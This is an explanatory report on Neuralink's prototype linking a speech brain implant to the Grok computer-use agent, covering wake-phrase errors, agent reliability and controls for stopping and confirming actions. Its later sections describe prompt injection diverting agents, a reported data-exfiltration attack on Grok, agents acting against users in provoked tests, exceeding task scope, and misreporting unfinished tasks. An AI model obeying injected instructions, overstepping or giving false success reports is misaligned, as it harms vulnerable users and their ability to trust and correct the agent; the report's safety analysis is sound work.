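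The other safeguard is an imagined password, the closest published equivalent to "Hey Neuralink". The decoder output text only if it detected the word "chittychittybangbang", which the researchers chose because it has many sounds and rarely comes up. T12 imagined 40 sentences with the keyword in front and the same 40 without it. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%). It decoded the sentences much less accurately, with a word error rate of about 43% on a 50-word vocabulary.

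The 98.75% figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the method would perform over a day. It combines missed keywords with false unlockings. Even if none of the 40 sentences without the keyword produced text, the true rate of false unlocking could plausibly be as high as 7%, or 21 in 300 sentences. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 such sentences in a row with no false unlocking.

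T12 was also imagining sentences she had just read on a screen rather than going about her day, and half of them contained the keyword. The researchers set the keyword's probability at 50% in their language model. Someone who makes ten requests a day among 300 other sentences uses a wake phrase in only about 3% of them, so a model with that setting will produce too many false detections.

In September 2026, the review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* still described the keyword as a demonstration in one participant. It presents a choice between automatic detection, which helps natural turn-taking, and a deliberate signal, which separates communication from other verbal activity. Neuralink's prototype uses both, with automatic detection for all speech and a deliberate phrase for the agent.

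### Matching the wake phrase

Software can look for the wake phrase in the decoded text, or a separate classifier can recognise it directly in the brain signals. Kunz and colleagues used the decoded text. This is simpler because the speech decoder already exists and engineers need only add the phrase to its dictionary and language model. That step is essential because "Neuralink" is unlikely to be in a standard dictionary.

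Requiring an exact match in the text may be too strict. If each word has a 5.8% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, both words of "Hey Neuralink" will be right about 89% of the time (0.942²), and the agent would miss about one request in nine. Engineers can reduce these misses by making the language model favour the phrase or by accepting near matches. Both changes also make other sentences more likely to trigger the agent.

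A classifier that works directly on brain signals could detect the wake phrase before the rest of the sentence becomes text. The system could then leave everything else undecoded, which is better for privacy. But the classifier would need many examples of Shock producing the phrase, many hours of him doing other things, and updates as his signals change. It would also be of little use when he already wants the decoder running for conversation. Matching the phrase in decoded text therefore seems more likely for a prototype that engineers built in days.

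The choice of phrase matters under either method. "Hey Neuralink" has about ten speech sounds, against fourteen in "chittychittybangbang", so a decoder has less to distinguish it by. Most people rarely say the company's name, but it is probably more common in a trial participant's home. Kunz and colleagues found that hearing a word produces a neural pattern similar to that of saying it. A visitor who says "Hey Neuralink" could therefore in principle help to trigger the agent, although a decoder that separates attempted speech from other activity well should not respond to it.

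Neuralink has disclosed the wake phrase and that speech detection is automatic, but not the detection threshold, the length of silence that ends a request or the matching method. It is also unclear whether Shock attempts to say the wake phrase or only imagines it, since even Antipov writes at one point that the user says it mentally.

### How often the agent would start by mistake

Even a low error rate can produce many false wakes, because ordinary sentences far outnumber requests. Suppose a user says 300 ordinary sentences a day and 1% of them wake the agent by mistake. That makes 3 false wakes. If the same user makes 10 real requests and the software detects 98% of them, there are 9.8 true wakes. The share of wakes that are false is then:

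3 / (3 + 9.8) ≈ 23%

So nearly one wake in four would be a mistake, although the software is right about 99% of ordinary sentences and 98% of requests.

These rates are assumptions, since Neuralink has published none. The figure of 300 sentences a day is realistic, perhaps low. Harrell communicated 183,060 sentences on 444 days of use, or about 412 a day, and at that number the share of false wakes rises to 30%. For someone who seldom uses the agent, with 300 ordinary sentences and only two requests a day, about 60% of wakes would be false.

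A stricter threshold causes fewer false wakes but more missed requests. The table shows the trade-off for 300 ordinary sentences and 10 requests a day. The rates are again invented, but any detector will show the same pattern.

| Threshold | Ordinary sentences that wake the agent | Requests detected | False wakes a day | Missed requests a day | Share of wakes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
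| Loose | 3% | 99.5% | 9 | 0.05 | 47% |
| Medium | 1% | 98% | 3 | 0.2 | 23% |
| Strict | 0.2% | 95% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Very strict | 0.03% | 80% | 0.09 | 2 | 1% |

Moving the threshold from medium to strict avoids eight false wakes for each extra missed request, which looks worthwhile. Tightening it further to very strict adds about three missed requests for each false wake it avoids, which might be worthwhile for an agent that can spend money, but not for one that only opens web pages. If the user has to confirm each request before it runs, a false wake does much less harm and the threshold can be looser.

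### How each failure looks to the user

When the software ends a sentence too early, the text on the screen stops while the user is still trying to speak. The rest may appear as a new sentence without the wake phrase, so the agent never receives it. A carer may notice that the user's mouth is still moving, or that the text ends on a word like "the" or "with". If the shortened request makes sense by itself, like "Delete the photos", only the user will know something is missing.

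Private words are hardest to deal with when the system speaks them aloud, because other people may hear them before the user can react. He then has to explain, through the same decoder, that he didn't mean to say them. The UC Davis system has a privacy mode, but it only stops the computer from saving data. The decoder keeps running, so private words could still appear on the screen. Stray fragments that appear while the user is resting or reading are an early sign that the detector is too sensitive.

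If the agent starts unasked, the cursor moves or a window opens. A carer can easily see this but can't tell whether the user silently requested it. If the agent played a short sound and displayed the words that triggered it, the user and carer could both check immediately.

An ignored request is harder to diagnose because nothing happens. The detector may have missed the start of speech, the decoder may have got the wake phrase wrong, or the agent may have failed. According to Particle News, an earlier version of Shock's system took a few seconds to respond, and during such a delay a user could easily repeat a request that was already being processed. The phone might also read "Hey Neuralink, open my email" aloud instead of sending it to the agent.

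新智元 reports that Shock's lock screen shows whether the implant is connected. Adding indicators for "speech detected" and "wake phrase recognised" would show him which part had failed. An outside evaluator would still have trouble counting ignored requests, because a log of the times the agent started has no entry for a request the software never detected. Someone has to record what Shock was trying to do, either by giving him requests to make at set times or by asking him afterwards.

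## Passing the task to Grok and running it on the computer

Once the software recognises "Hey Neuralink", it has a line of text such as "open YouTube", which an AI agent must turn into clicks and keystrokes. According to Antipov and 新智元, the implant and decoder supply the words and Grok does not read brain signals, so it receives the same input as if someone had typed the request.

Neuralink could replace Grok with another company's agent without operating on Kenneth Shock or retraining his decoder. Grok receives no signal from his brain showing that he hesitated over a word or changed his mind halfway through.

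### From decoded words to a prompt

Neuralink has not published the prompt, or input text, that it sends to Grok. The software probably removes the wake phrase and may add instructions from the engineers. It would be useful to tell the model that the request came from a speech decoder and may contain words that only sound like the intended ones. The model is then more likely to read "pay the phone pill" as a request to pay the phone bill.

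Sending only the decoder's final sentence discards information. Suppose the decoder gives "call Dan" a 52% chance and "call Jan" 48%. The prompt would contain "call Dan", with no sign that "call Jan" was almost as likely. If the software sent both versions, the agent could check Shock's contacts and find only a Jan, or ask him which he meant. The UC Davis decoder already produces a ranked list of candidate sentences, so sending more than one would take little extra work. Still, engineers building a prototype in days may well have sent only the top one.

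The length of the request is a harder problem. *Approvals, security, and privacy*, a guide from Grok's maker, SpaceXAI, advises users to state what the agent may do and where it must stop. Its sample request is 32 words long and includes a "do not". At Neuralink's reported speed of 75 words a minute, Shock would need about 26 seconds to say it. At the reported 5.8% word error rate, all 32 words would be correct only about 15% of the time, assuming errors are independent. If the decoder dropped the "not", the request would tell the agent to do something Shock meant to forbid.

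A BCI user would do better to write the limits once and store them. SpaceXAI recommends putting permanent limits in the agent's description, with "Ask first" rules for actions such as sending, deleting and buying. A carer could type these in and take time to check them, so Shock would only have to say the task.

### Reading the screen and acting on it

Computer-use agents from different companies work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes ChatGPT reading the screen, clicking and typing in apps that the user allows, for example to start a playlist in Spotify. Anthropic describes its model Claude opening a program, clicking through the buttons and taking a screenshot of the result. A typical agent repeats these steps:

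1. Software takes a picture of the screen and gives it to the model with the request.
2. The model works out what to do next and outputs an action, such as a click at a certain position or some text to type.
3. Software carries out the action.
4. Software takes a new picture, and the model compares it with what the action should have produced.
5. The model chooses another action, asks the user a question or ends the task.

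To open YouTube, the agent might click the browser icon, see an empty page, type the address, see YouTube's home page and stop. It could also open the address with a single command. Agents often take such shortcuts. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that Claude may use the screen when it has no connector, a direct link to the program it needs. Using the screen is slower but works with almost anything, including websites that other software can't access directly.

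The agent can fail at each step. It may take its screenshot before a page has loaded, click an advertisement just above the right link, or mistake a sign-in page for the finished task. It may also fail to stop. *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, a developer's guide (Copes, 2026), lists a bot that "loops or keeps talking" among the common failures. Reading the screen also exposes the agent to malicious instructions on web pages.

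A carer can see the agent's mistakes, such as clicking the same button five times, more easily than decoding errors. The final screen is weaker evidence than the actions themselves, because an agent can reach the right page after changing a setting on the way. An outside evaluator would need a screen recording and a log of the actions, and would have to check what had changed on the computer as well as whether YouTube was open.

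### Which Grok, and on whose computer

Grok's maker calls itself SpaceXAI, so 新智元's "SpaceXSI" was a misspelling. The company has published a good deal about its agents, but Neuralink has not said how its prototype uses them. The missing details are:

- Version: which Grok model handled the request.
- Location: whether the agent ran on Shock's computer or on one in a data centre.
- Permissions: which actions it could take without asking.
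- Accounts: whether it could reach his email, messages, files or payment details.
- Success rate: how many requests it completed, out of how many attempts.
- Delay: how long it took to start and to finish.

Neuralink could have built the link in at least three ways. It could have used Grok Computer. Claw Times, a minor website, reported in April 2026 that this agent was in private testing and that it sees the screen and moves the cursor on the user's own PC. Neuralink could also have used Grok Bot, which SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) announced as an early beta on 11 August. Or its engineers could have connected a Grok model to their own control software, since SpaceXAI sells developers access to its models.

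Grok Bot has the best public documentation. *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, from the AI coding tool maker Cursor, describes it as a computer-use agent that runs in Cursor's cloud. Each user gets a separate virtual computer there and uses the apps on their own devices only for chat, review and approvals. According to SpaceXAI, a bot runs commands on the user's own machine only if the user has enabled this and approves.

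新智元 writes that Grok started up on the computer and took over the screen. This description fits Grok Computer or custom software better than a remote machine, but it is weak evidence because a short clip of a remote screen in a window could look much the same.

Where the agent runs affects which programs and accounts a mistake can reach. On Shock's own computer, it could open any program he was already signed in to, while in the cloud it would start with much less access, because a bot can use only the accounts its user grants it. That protection shrinks as he adds accounts, since sign-ins and files persist between tasks, as SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps* explains. All the bots on a user's account also share these sign-ins and files. Copes stresses that setting up separate bots for entertainment and banking would therefore not keep the entertainment bot away from the bank account.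 A cloud agent also keeps working while the laptop is closed, so a carer could not stop it by shutting the lid.

The name "Grok" leaves some doubt about which model was used. Grok Bot can send tasks to models from other companies, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5, so if Neuralink used Grok Bot, another company's model could have done some of the work. SpaceXAI also notes that the set of models changes over time, so an evaluator who repeated the test a month later might unknowingly test a different model.

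Opening YouTube reveals almost nothing about permissions or accounts, because anyone can open the site without signing in.

### One sentence or many clicks

The saving depends on the task and on what the user would otherwise have to do. The table shows the work for three tasks, assuming that the user controls a cursor by thought, each movement and click together take two seconds, and nothing goes wrong. For the last two tasks, the user is also assumed to type by selecting letters on an on-screen keyboard. The third task is to search for a channel with a 12-letter name and play its newest video.

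| Task by cursor | Movements | Clicks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the browser, then a YouTube bookmark | 2 | 2 | 4 seconds |
| Open the browser and type "youtube.com" | 14 | 14 | 28 seconds |
| Open YouTube, find a channel and play its newest video | 19 | 19 | 38 seconds |

"Hey Neuralink, open YouTube" is four words, which take 3.2 seconds at 75 words a minute. If the software then waited for six seconds of silence before processing the sentence, as the UC Davis system does, Grok would receive the request 10 or 11 seconds after Shock began. By then, a user with good cursor control and a bookmark would already be watching a video. For the task in Neuralink's clip, the agent saves little effort and may well take longer than using the cursor.

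The third task suits an agent better. "Hey Neuralink, play the newest video from my daughter's channel" is ten words and takes 8 seconds. After the silence, Grok might need eight actions, which would take 24 seconds at an assumed three seconds each and bring the total to about 40. The cursor takes about as long, at 38 seconds, but the user has to work the whole time, compared with only 8 seconds when using Grok. For someone with ALS who tires easily, this saved effort is the main benefit, and it grows with the length of the task.

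Part of this gain comes from the speech decoder, not the agent. A user who can dictate the channel's name into the search box avoids 12 of the 19 movements and clicks, leaving 14 seconds of pointing plus the dictation. A fair test would therefore compare the agent with a cursor and dictation used together, at least for users who can control both. No published account shows how well Shock can control a cursor.

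### When direct control is better

Direct control also suits work that the user doesn't want an agent to see. An agent has to read the screen to act on it, and it would probably send screenshots to a model in a data centre. Someone reading a medical letter or a message from a spouse may prefer direct control, which is slower but keeps the text on their own computer.

Exploring is different because the user doesn't yet know what to ask for. Someone looking through old photographs may stop at one they had forgotten. If they asked Grok to "show me a good photo from 2015" instead, Grok would choose the photo for them.

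Precise work can take longer to describe than to do. Moving a picture slightly to the left takes one drag with a cursor, but a spoken instruction may need several corrections. Games are harder still, because a picture of the screen can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Copes advises against relying on Grok Bot for real-time work.

Even in a task that suits an agent, Grok Bot's user must take over the computer for passwords, two-factor codes and the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, according to SpaceXAI. Shock would need a cursor, a keyboard or his wife's help for these steps. Without any of them, he could get stuck on a task that the agent had almost finished.

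### How reliable computer-use agents are

The best-known test of how well AI agents operate a desktop computer is OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues published in 2024. It has 369 tasks in real programs, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. After each attempt, a script checks whether the computer is in the right state. In the original study, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model 12%. On a revised version of the test, Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what an agent could do by the time of Neuralink's video.

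Grok has no comparable published score. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) reports ten tests of the model the company released in August, but none measures control of a desktop by mouse and keyboard. The results do place the model among the best at long tasks. On GDPval-AA, a test of knowledge work, it scored 1753 on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

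The version matters here. Grok 4.5, released only about a month earlier, scored 1526 on the same test. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the newer model's work would win about 79% of direct comparisons with the older one's:

1 / (1 + 10^(−227/400)) ≈ 0.79

Scores also depend heavily on how hard a test is. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which measures work done through typed commands, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). SpaceXAI reports 26% on version 3.0. The model completed about half the tasks in a test of banking customer service. In a legal test it completed only 15.8%, although that was the highest score of the four models SpaceXAI compared.

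The everyday requests Shock is likely to make are far easier than most of these tasks. An agent that fails a difficult legal assignment can still open YouTube nearly every time. The low scores matter more for jobs such as appealing an insurance decision, where the agent would save the user the most effort but its work would be hardest for the user to check.

### How small errors add up

A task succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds. If each of n steps has the same chance p of working, and a failure at any step ruins the task, the chance of success is:

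P = pⁿ

For 20 steps at 99% each, that gives 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so the agent would fail nearly one task in five. The table shows how quickly the result changes. The last row uses the average number of turns (rounds of model output) that Grok 4.6 took per task in Artificial Analysis's test of long office jobs.

| Steps | 95% each | 99% each | 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
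| 53 | 7% | 59% | 95% |

Taking fewer steps helps as much as making each step more reliable. In the same test, Claude Opus 5 took about 103 turns per task. If each turn had a 99% chance of success, all 103 would succeed only 36% of the time. But Opus 5 scored higher than Grok, so it must have made fewer mistakes per turn or corrected more of them.

The formula mainly leaves out the agent's ability to correct its mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong menu can see the error in the next picture of the screen and close the menu. If it catches and repairs half its mistakes, the rate of lasting mistakes falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 82% to 90%. SpaceXAI reports, without giving figures, that Grok 4.6 checked its own work more often on long tasks.

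Some mistakes can't be undone, so a task with twenty browsing steps is much safer than one with nineteen browsing steps and a payment, even at the same error rate.

Decoding errors come on top of this. Neuralink's word error rate suggests that 55% of ten-word requests are decoded perfectly. If so, and if 82% of 20-step tasks succeed, both happen 45% of the time. That figure is too low for most requests, because many wrong words are harmless and agents correct some of their own mistakes.

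### Earlier links between implants and assistants

Synchron, a rival company, connected a brain implant to AI assistants in 2024. Its device sits in a blood vessel next to the motor cortex, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. In July the company announced a chat feature that used OpenAI's models to suggest replies for the user to pick from. In September it showed Mark, a 64-year-old man with ALS, using Amazon's Alexa. He selected tiles on a tablet to turn on lights, make video calls and play music.

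Each tile stood for a known request, so Alexa did not have to interpret a decoded sentence. If Mark selected the wrong tile, the worst result was one of the other actions on the screen. With Neuralink's link, a user can ask for anything he can put into words, so a decoding error can produce a request that isn't limited to a fixed set of actions.

In May 2025, Apple announced an input standard for BCIs, with Synchron as the first company to use it. The standard lets an iPhone, iPad or Vision Pro headset recognise an implant as its own type of input instead of treating it as a mouse or some other device. The Apple device can also send the decoder information about what is on the screen, which helps it work out what the user is trying to select. Synchron showed a participant controlling an iPad this way in August 2025. The standard makes each selection easier, whereas an agent reduces the number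 of selections. It is unclear whether Neuralink uses Apple's standard.

Researchers have also tested shared control, in which software helps while the user keeps steering. *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance during grasping* (Downey et al., 2016) describes tests with two people with tetraplegia who moved a robotic arm through brain implants. When the hand came near an object, a vision system helped position the hand for a secure grip. Both participants moved objects more successfully with this help. One of them also had to choose between two objects close together, and lifted one in 92% of trials.

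In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Lee and colleagues used electrodes on the scalp, which give a much weaker signal than an implant. Their software estimated which target the user was steering towards and helped the cursor get there. A participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times the rate he managed without this help. A second AI system let him move blocks with a robotic arm, which he could not do unaided.

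In both studies, the user's brain signals kept arriving throughout the movement, so the user could steer against a wrong guess by the software. Grok, however, receives one sentence and then acts without further signals unless the user gives another command.

Neuralink's version is new because it connects silent speech to an agent that can take many kinds of request and carry them out over several steps. Synchron's user chose from fixed options, and Bradford Smith, another Neuralink participant, had Grok draft replies but not operate his computer. The parts already existed, though, and a person whose speech BCI could type into a computer program could already have dictated a request to an agent and pressed Enter. The wake phrase removes the need to press Enter, so the user loses a natural moment to reread the request before the agent starts.

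## Checking, stopping and correcting the agent

Most people can stop an AI agent that is making a mistake by grabbing the mouse, pressing a key or closing the laptop. Kenneth Shock may have to stop Grok through the same implant he used to start it. If a weak brain signal turned his request into the wrong words, it may also garble his attempt to cancel.

Euronews' *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026) describes disabled people controlling Grok by thought. However, accounts of Neuralink's clip only describe Shock starting a task, not interrupting it, changing it halfway or reversing it. The clip is a short promotional video, so Neuralink may have built ways to do all of these without showing them.

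### Ways to stop the agent

A spoken "stop" is the obvious choice because Shock already has a speech decoder, but it would be slow if the software treated it like any other sentence. With the UC Davis system's six-second silence and processing time, plus two seconds for Shock to notice the mistake and say the word, Grok would keep working for nine or ten seconds. At an assumed three seconds per action, Grok could take three more actions in that time, including clicking "Send".

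Engineers could remove most of this delay by looking for "stop" in the decoder's running output. They could also make the software much more sensitive to "stop" than to the wake phrase, because a false stop usually delays the user by only a few seconds. If he says 20 ordinary sentences a day while an agent is working, and the software mistakes 3% of them for "stop", he would get about four needless interruptions a week. That is tolerable if the agent pauses and can resume, but less so if it abandons a half-completed form.

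If a user said "stop" twice, and each attempt had an independent 5.8% chance of failing, both would fail about once in 300 times. In practice, tiredness or a weak signal would probably spoil both attempts, so repeating the command would help less than this figure suggests.

A neural cursor, which the user moves by thought, could still work when the speech decoder fails, because a separate decoder handles movement. One implant can provide both speech and mouse clicks, as Casey Harrell's does at UC Davis. 新智元 writes that Shock picks replacement words on his phone's keyboard by thought. This suggests he can select things without speaking, although the article doesn't explain how. A cursor is awkward if the agent works on the same computer, because the user and the agent then control the same pointer. A stop button on Shock's phone would avoid this.

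With eye tracking, a camera follows the user's gaze, and the user selects a button by looking at it, without using the implant. Harrell already selects buttons this way, and many people with ALS can still move their eyes after losing most other movement. Whether Shock has an eye tracker is unknown.

| Way to stop | If the speech decoder fails | If the implant's wireless link fails | Main weakness |
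|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken "stop" | Lost | Lost | Slow if the software waits for a full sentence |
| Neural cursor | Works if movement has its own decoder | Lost | The agent may be moving the same pointer |
| Eye tracking | Works | Works | Poor light or a shifted head can disrupt it |
| Button pressed by hand | Works | Works | ALS gradually takes away the movement it needs |
| Carer | Works | Works | Someone has to be there and realise that something is wrong |
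| Timeout | Works | Works | The agent keeps working until the limit |

A carer can't tell from the screen whether Shock asked for what the agent is doing, so the two should agree on a signal for "stop it", such as a long look upwards. If the agent runs in a data centre, the carer would also need access to Shock's Grok account.

A simple timeout ends any task that runs too long. It catches an agent stuck in a loop, but at three seconds per action, a three-minute limit still allows 60 actions. A better version would pause the agent whenever the implant's wireless link drops. For a user who can't move, this may be the most valuable safeguard, because the agent would stop as soon as he loses the ability to object. Neuralink's software already tracks the connection and displays it on Shock's lock screen. The main drawback is that brief dropouts would interrupt harmless tasks, but waiting a few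 seconds before pausing would prevent most of these interruptions.

The same reasoning applies to messages such as "Sending in ten seconds unless you cancel". A user whose implant has disconnected can't cancel, so the software would treat a technical fault as consent. For any serious action, the software should treat the lack of a response as a refusal.

If the user notices a mistake only after the agent has clicked "Send", even an instant stop comes too late, so mistakes have to be caught before the click.

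### From the decoded request to undo

The table separates the controls that Neuralink has partly shown from those it has not described. Controls it has not described may still exist, and Grok's own software may supply some of them.

| Control | What published accounts show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Display the request | Decoded text on the iPhone keyboard, with replacement words | Whether Shock sees a request before Grok receives it |
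| Confirm it | A September speech demonstration in which the user confirmed a phrase | Whether requests to Grok need confirmation |
| Limit permissions | No details | Which programs, accounts and payments Grok can use |
| Display progress | Grok's actions on the screen | Whether longer tasks come with a summary |
| Pause before serious steps | No details | Which steps count as serious, if any |
| Keep a log | No details | What the system records and who can read it |
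| Undo | Replacing wrong words in text | Whether Shock can reverse what Grok has done |

The display should come first because only Shock can tell that "call Jan" should have been "call Dan". It is needed even if a system does well in formal tests. Губайловский reports that Harrell's system was more than 99% accurate in controlled tests but 92% in everyday life. According to 新智元, Neuralink's engineers went through several versions of the correction screen during the 72-hour session, so they seem to have taken correction seriously. They could use the same list of replacement words for requests to Grok.

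The display should also show what the agent intends to do. Shock might see that the decoder has correctly written "message Dan" and approve it, without realising that Grok has picked the wrong Dan from his contacts. If the display shows "Send this to Dan Miller", he can catch both the decoder's mistakes and Grok's.

A confirmation step then keeps the agent from acting until the user agrees. Antipov describes the software passing a recognised request to the agent and doesn't mention this step, but a short news report could easily leave it out. Confirmation stops most false wakes from starting a task. If the agent wakes by mistake three times a day, and stray brain activity then produces a false "yes" 1% of the time, an unwanted task would start about once a month instead of three times a day.

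"Yes" is a poor word for confirming a request, because Shock may be answering his wife while a request is waiting. A less common phrase would be safer, and confirming with his eyes, a cursor or a button would be better still. If the decoder has turned "fifteen" into "fifty", it may make the same mistake when he repeats the amount. Selecting the amount on a screen uses a different signal, so the same decoding error can't affect both steps.

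Permissions limit the damage when the user misses a mistake. Shock could let Grok play videos freely, message only saved contacts and never open his bank's website. SpaceXAI's "Ask first" rules are weaker than a technical limit because they work only if the model follows them. An agent with no access to the bank account can't send money from it, even if it misunderstands the user or is misled by a malicious web page.

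A progress display should be readable at a glance, for example "Pharmacy open, adding item 1 of 2". Without it, the user has to follow a stream of clicks, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent. Faster agents are harder to follow. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* presents it as an advantage that the model needs half as many steps as other leading models. Fewer steps leave fewer places for an error but also give a slow user less time to object.

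A pause before a serious step lets the user check the recipient the agent has chosen, the message it has written or the basket it has filled, none of which existed when the user confirmed the original request. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should build this final check from the data the agent is about to submit. A model that has misunderstood the task may describe what it was supposed to do instead of what it is about to do.

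A useful log would record the decoded words and their close alternatives, the user's confirmation, each action and the final state of the screen. An evaluator could later use it to tell whether the decoder or the agent caused a wrong order. A log of one household's requests would also be extremely private.

Undo works well for local changes, such as moving a file or editing a document, but poorly once something has reached another person or company. Delaying messages by five minutes before they are sent can help, but the user still has to notice a mistake in that time and have a working way to cancel.

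### What Grok's safety tests show

An agent can catch a misdecoded request only when the request conflicts with something the agent can see. If the decoder produces "cancel my Tuesday appointment" but the calendar shows only one on Thursday, a good agent will ask the user. A weaker one may accept the error and cancel something else.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a rate of 0.04% for a related tendency called sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user confidently states a wrong one. This is encouraging for requests that contradict the facts, but it offers no protection when "fifteen dollars" is misread as "fifty dollars", because the wrong amount doesn't contradict any fact.

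Prompt injection can also redirect an agent. Someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model treats them as though they came from its user. The standard test for this in Grok's safety documents is AgentDojo. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), it measures how often such an attack diverts the model to a malicious task, such as sending an email or leaking private data.

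The results got much worse from Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20. The table draws on the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), both from xAI, which has since changed its name to SpaceXAI. Where Grok 4.1 has two figures, the first is for the version with extended reasoning and the second is for the version without it.

| Behaviour tested | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text diverts the agent (AgentDojo) | 5% / 1% | 33% |
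| The agent carries out an openly malicious task (AgentHarm) | 14% / 4% | 30% |
| The model cooperates with misuse that its standing instructions encourage | 20% | 32% |
| The agent acts against the user in scenarios designed to provoke it | 22% | 14% |

At an attack success rate of 33%, a third of the web pages that contain an attack would hijack the agent, but very few pages contain one. Suppose one page in 10,000 does, and the agent reads 50 pages a day. It would meet about 1.8 attacks a year. At a 33% success rate, an attack would succeed roughly once every 20 months. At 5%, one would succeed about every 11 years. The share of hostile pages is invented, and an attacker who targeted implant users would make it much higher.

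The difference between the versions may partly reflect how xAI ran the test. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports that adding a warning about attacks to a model's standing instructions made it much more resistant to them. Neuralink could easily add such a warning to every request. But Grok 4.20 follows standing instructions more closely, and xAI links this to the model's greater vulnerability to misuse, so standing instructions can also make the model less safe.

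The document for Grok 4.6, published in August 2026, includes no AgentDojo result. It reports that users' attempts to talk the model into breaking its rules succeeded 0.04% of the time in a standard set and 3.9% in another. These figures can't substitute for an AgentDojo result because they measure attacks by the user, whereas the risk to Shock would be an attack by someone else.

Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported on 20 August that researchers had made Grok leak users' chats and other personal information. The attack still worked that day, although the researchers had told Grok's developer about it in June. Ars Technica argues that language models cannot fix the underlying weakness. If so, the best protection is to avoid giving the agent access to private accounts.

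Other models may resist such attacks better. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Claude Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Cherny was promoting his own company's product, so his claim is weaker evidence than results from the same test on both models would be. It does suggest that Grok 4.20's result was avoidable for AI agents in 2026. For Shock, the choice of model could matter as much as the design of the confirmation screen.

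AgentHarm measures whether a model refuses openly malicious tasks such as fraud. Grok 4.20 refused almost all harmful requests in chat but carried out 30% of the malicious tasks it received as an agent. A user therefore can't rely on refusal as a final safeguard if a visitor or an intruder gives the agent a malicious task. Refusal would also rarely help with decoding errors, because a payment to the wrong person looks legitimate.

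An agent can also do more than the user asked, such as booking a table when asked only to find a restaurant. In xAI's tests, Grok 4.20 sometimes acted on its own against the people it worked for, but only in scenarios that gave it wide powers and evidence of extreme wrongdoing, such as the deliberate flooding of a village. These results are weak evidence about smaller oversteps, such as an unwanted booking. FrontierCode, one of the programming tests for Grok 4.6, checks whether the model stays within the scope of its task. Grok 4.6 scored 61.3%, but the score also covers correctness and style, so it can't show how often the model did more than it was asked.

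An incomplete report is the hardest of these failures for the user to notice. Suppose Grok tries to reorder a medicine, the pharmacy's website requires a new prescription, and Grok reports that it has submitted the order. The user believes the medicine is coming. An agent diverted by a hostile page may also leave that out of its report.

SpaceXAI's closest tests measure honesty and accuracy in answers. Grok 4.6 made dishonest statements under pressure in 1.9% of cases, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5, and unsupported claims in 1.7% of answers to factual questions, up from 0.98%. Both rates are low, but they rose while the model became better at long tasks. Neither test measures whether an agent's report matches what it did on the computer, which a user like Shock needs to know.

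Requiring an agent to prove that it succeeded can help. SpaceXAI describes a trial in which an early version of Grok 4.6 tried to speed up the software that runs it. The company required the model to confirm each gain in the complete system before submitting a change. The model worked through 297 ideas in five hours and discarded several that had passed smaller tests but made no overall difference. Similarly, an agent placing a pharmacy order could be required to find an order number on the screen before reporting success, and to show that number to the user.

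A newer model may do this better without prompting. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* says Grok 4.7 verifies results more carefully than Grok 4.6, although none of the scores in the announcement measures that ability separately. It is unclear which version Neuralink used, so none of these figures can serve as an error rate for Shock's system.

### Four tasks

The right controls depend on what can go wrong and whether anyone can fix it afterwards. The table applies this to four requests that Shock might make.

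| Task | Worst plausible error | Can he undo it? | Justified confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a video | Something embarrassing plays in front of visitors | Mostly, by stopping it | None |
| Message a friend | A private or reversed message reaches the wrong person | Only before someone reads it | One check of the recipient and full text |
| Reorder medicine | The wrong drug or strength arrives and he takes it | The order perhaps, the harm perhaps not | A check of drug, strength and quantity, then a second person's check on delivery |
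| Transfer money | A large sum goes to a stranger | Often not | A check of payee and amount through a separate channel, with a fixed limit |

When Shock asks for a video, Grok can display the decoded title and start playing at once, because he can immediately see and hear if it's the wrong one. Permissions should stop the agent from buying or renting anything, which is the only expensive mistake it could make here. A log and a progress display add little for this task, but the stop control has to work even when the decoder fails, since an unwanted video may run for an hour.

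A message needs more care because a single decoding error can turn "I can't come on Friday" into "I can come on Friday". Shock should see the final text and the recipient's full name immediately before Grok sends the message. Approving the original request isn't enough if Grok has reworded it. Limiting the agent to saved contacts prevents it from messaging strangers, but not from confusing two friends. A delay of a minute or two before sending gives Shock another chance to cancel. Some apps can delete a sent message, but the recipient may already have read it.

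Speech decoders are prone to errors with the names of medicines. Hydroxyzine, which treats itching and anxiety, sounds like hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. If one is missing from the decoder's dictionary, the system may choose the other. The safest design would not decode the name at all. Grok could open the list of existing prescriptions and let Shock select one, but it would have no permission to change the dose or add a drug.

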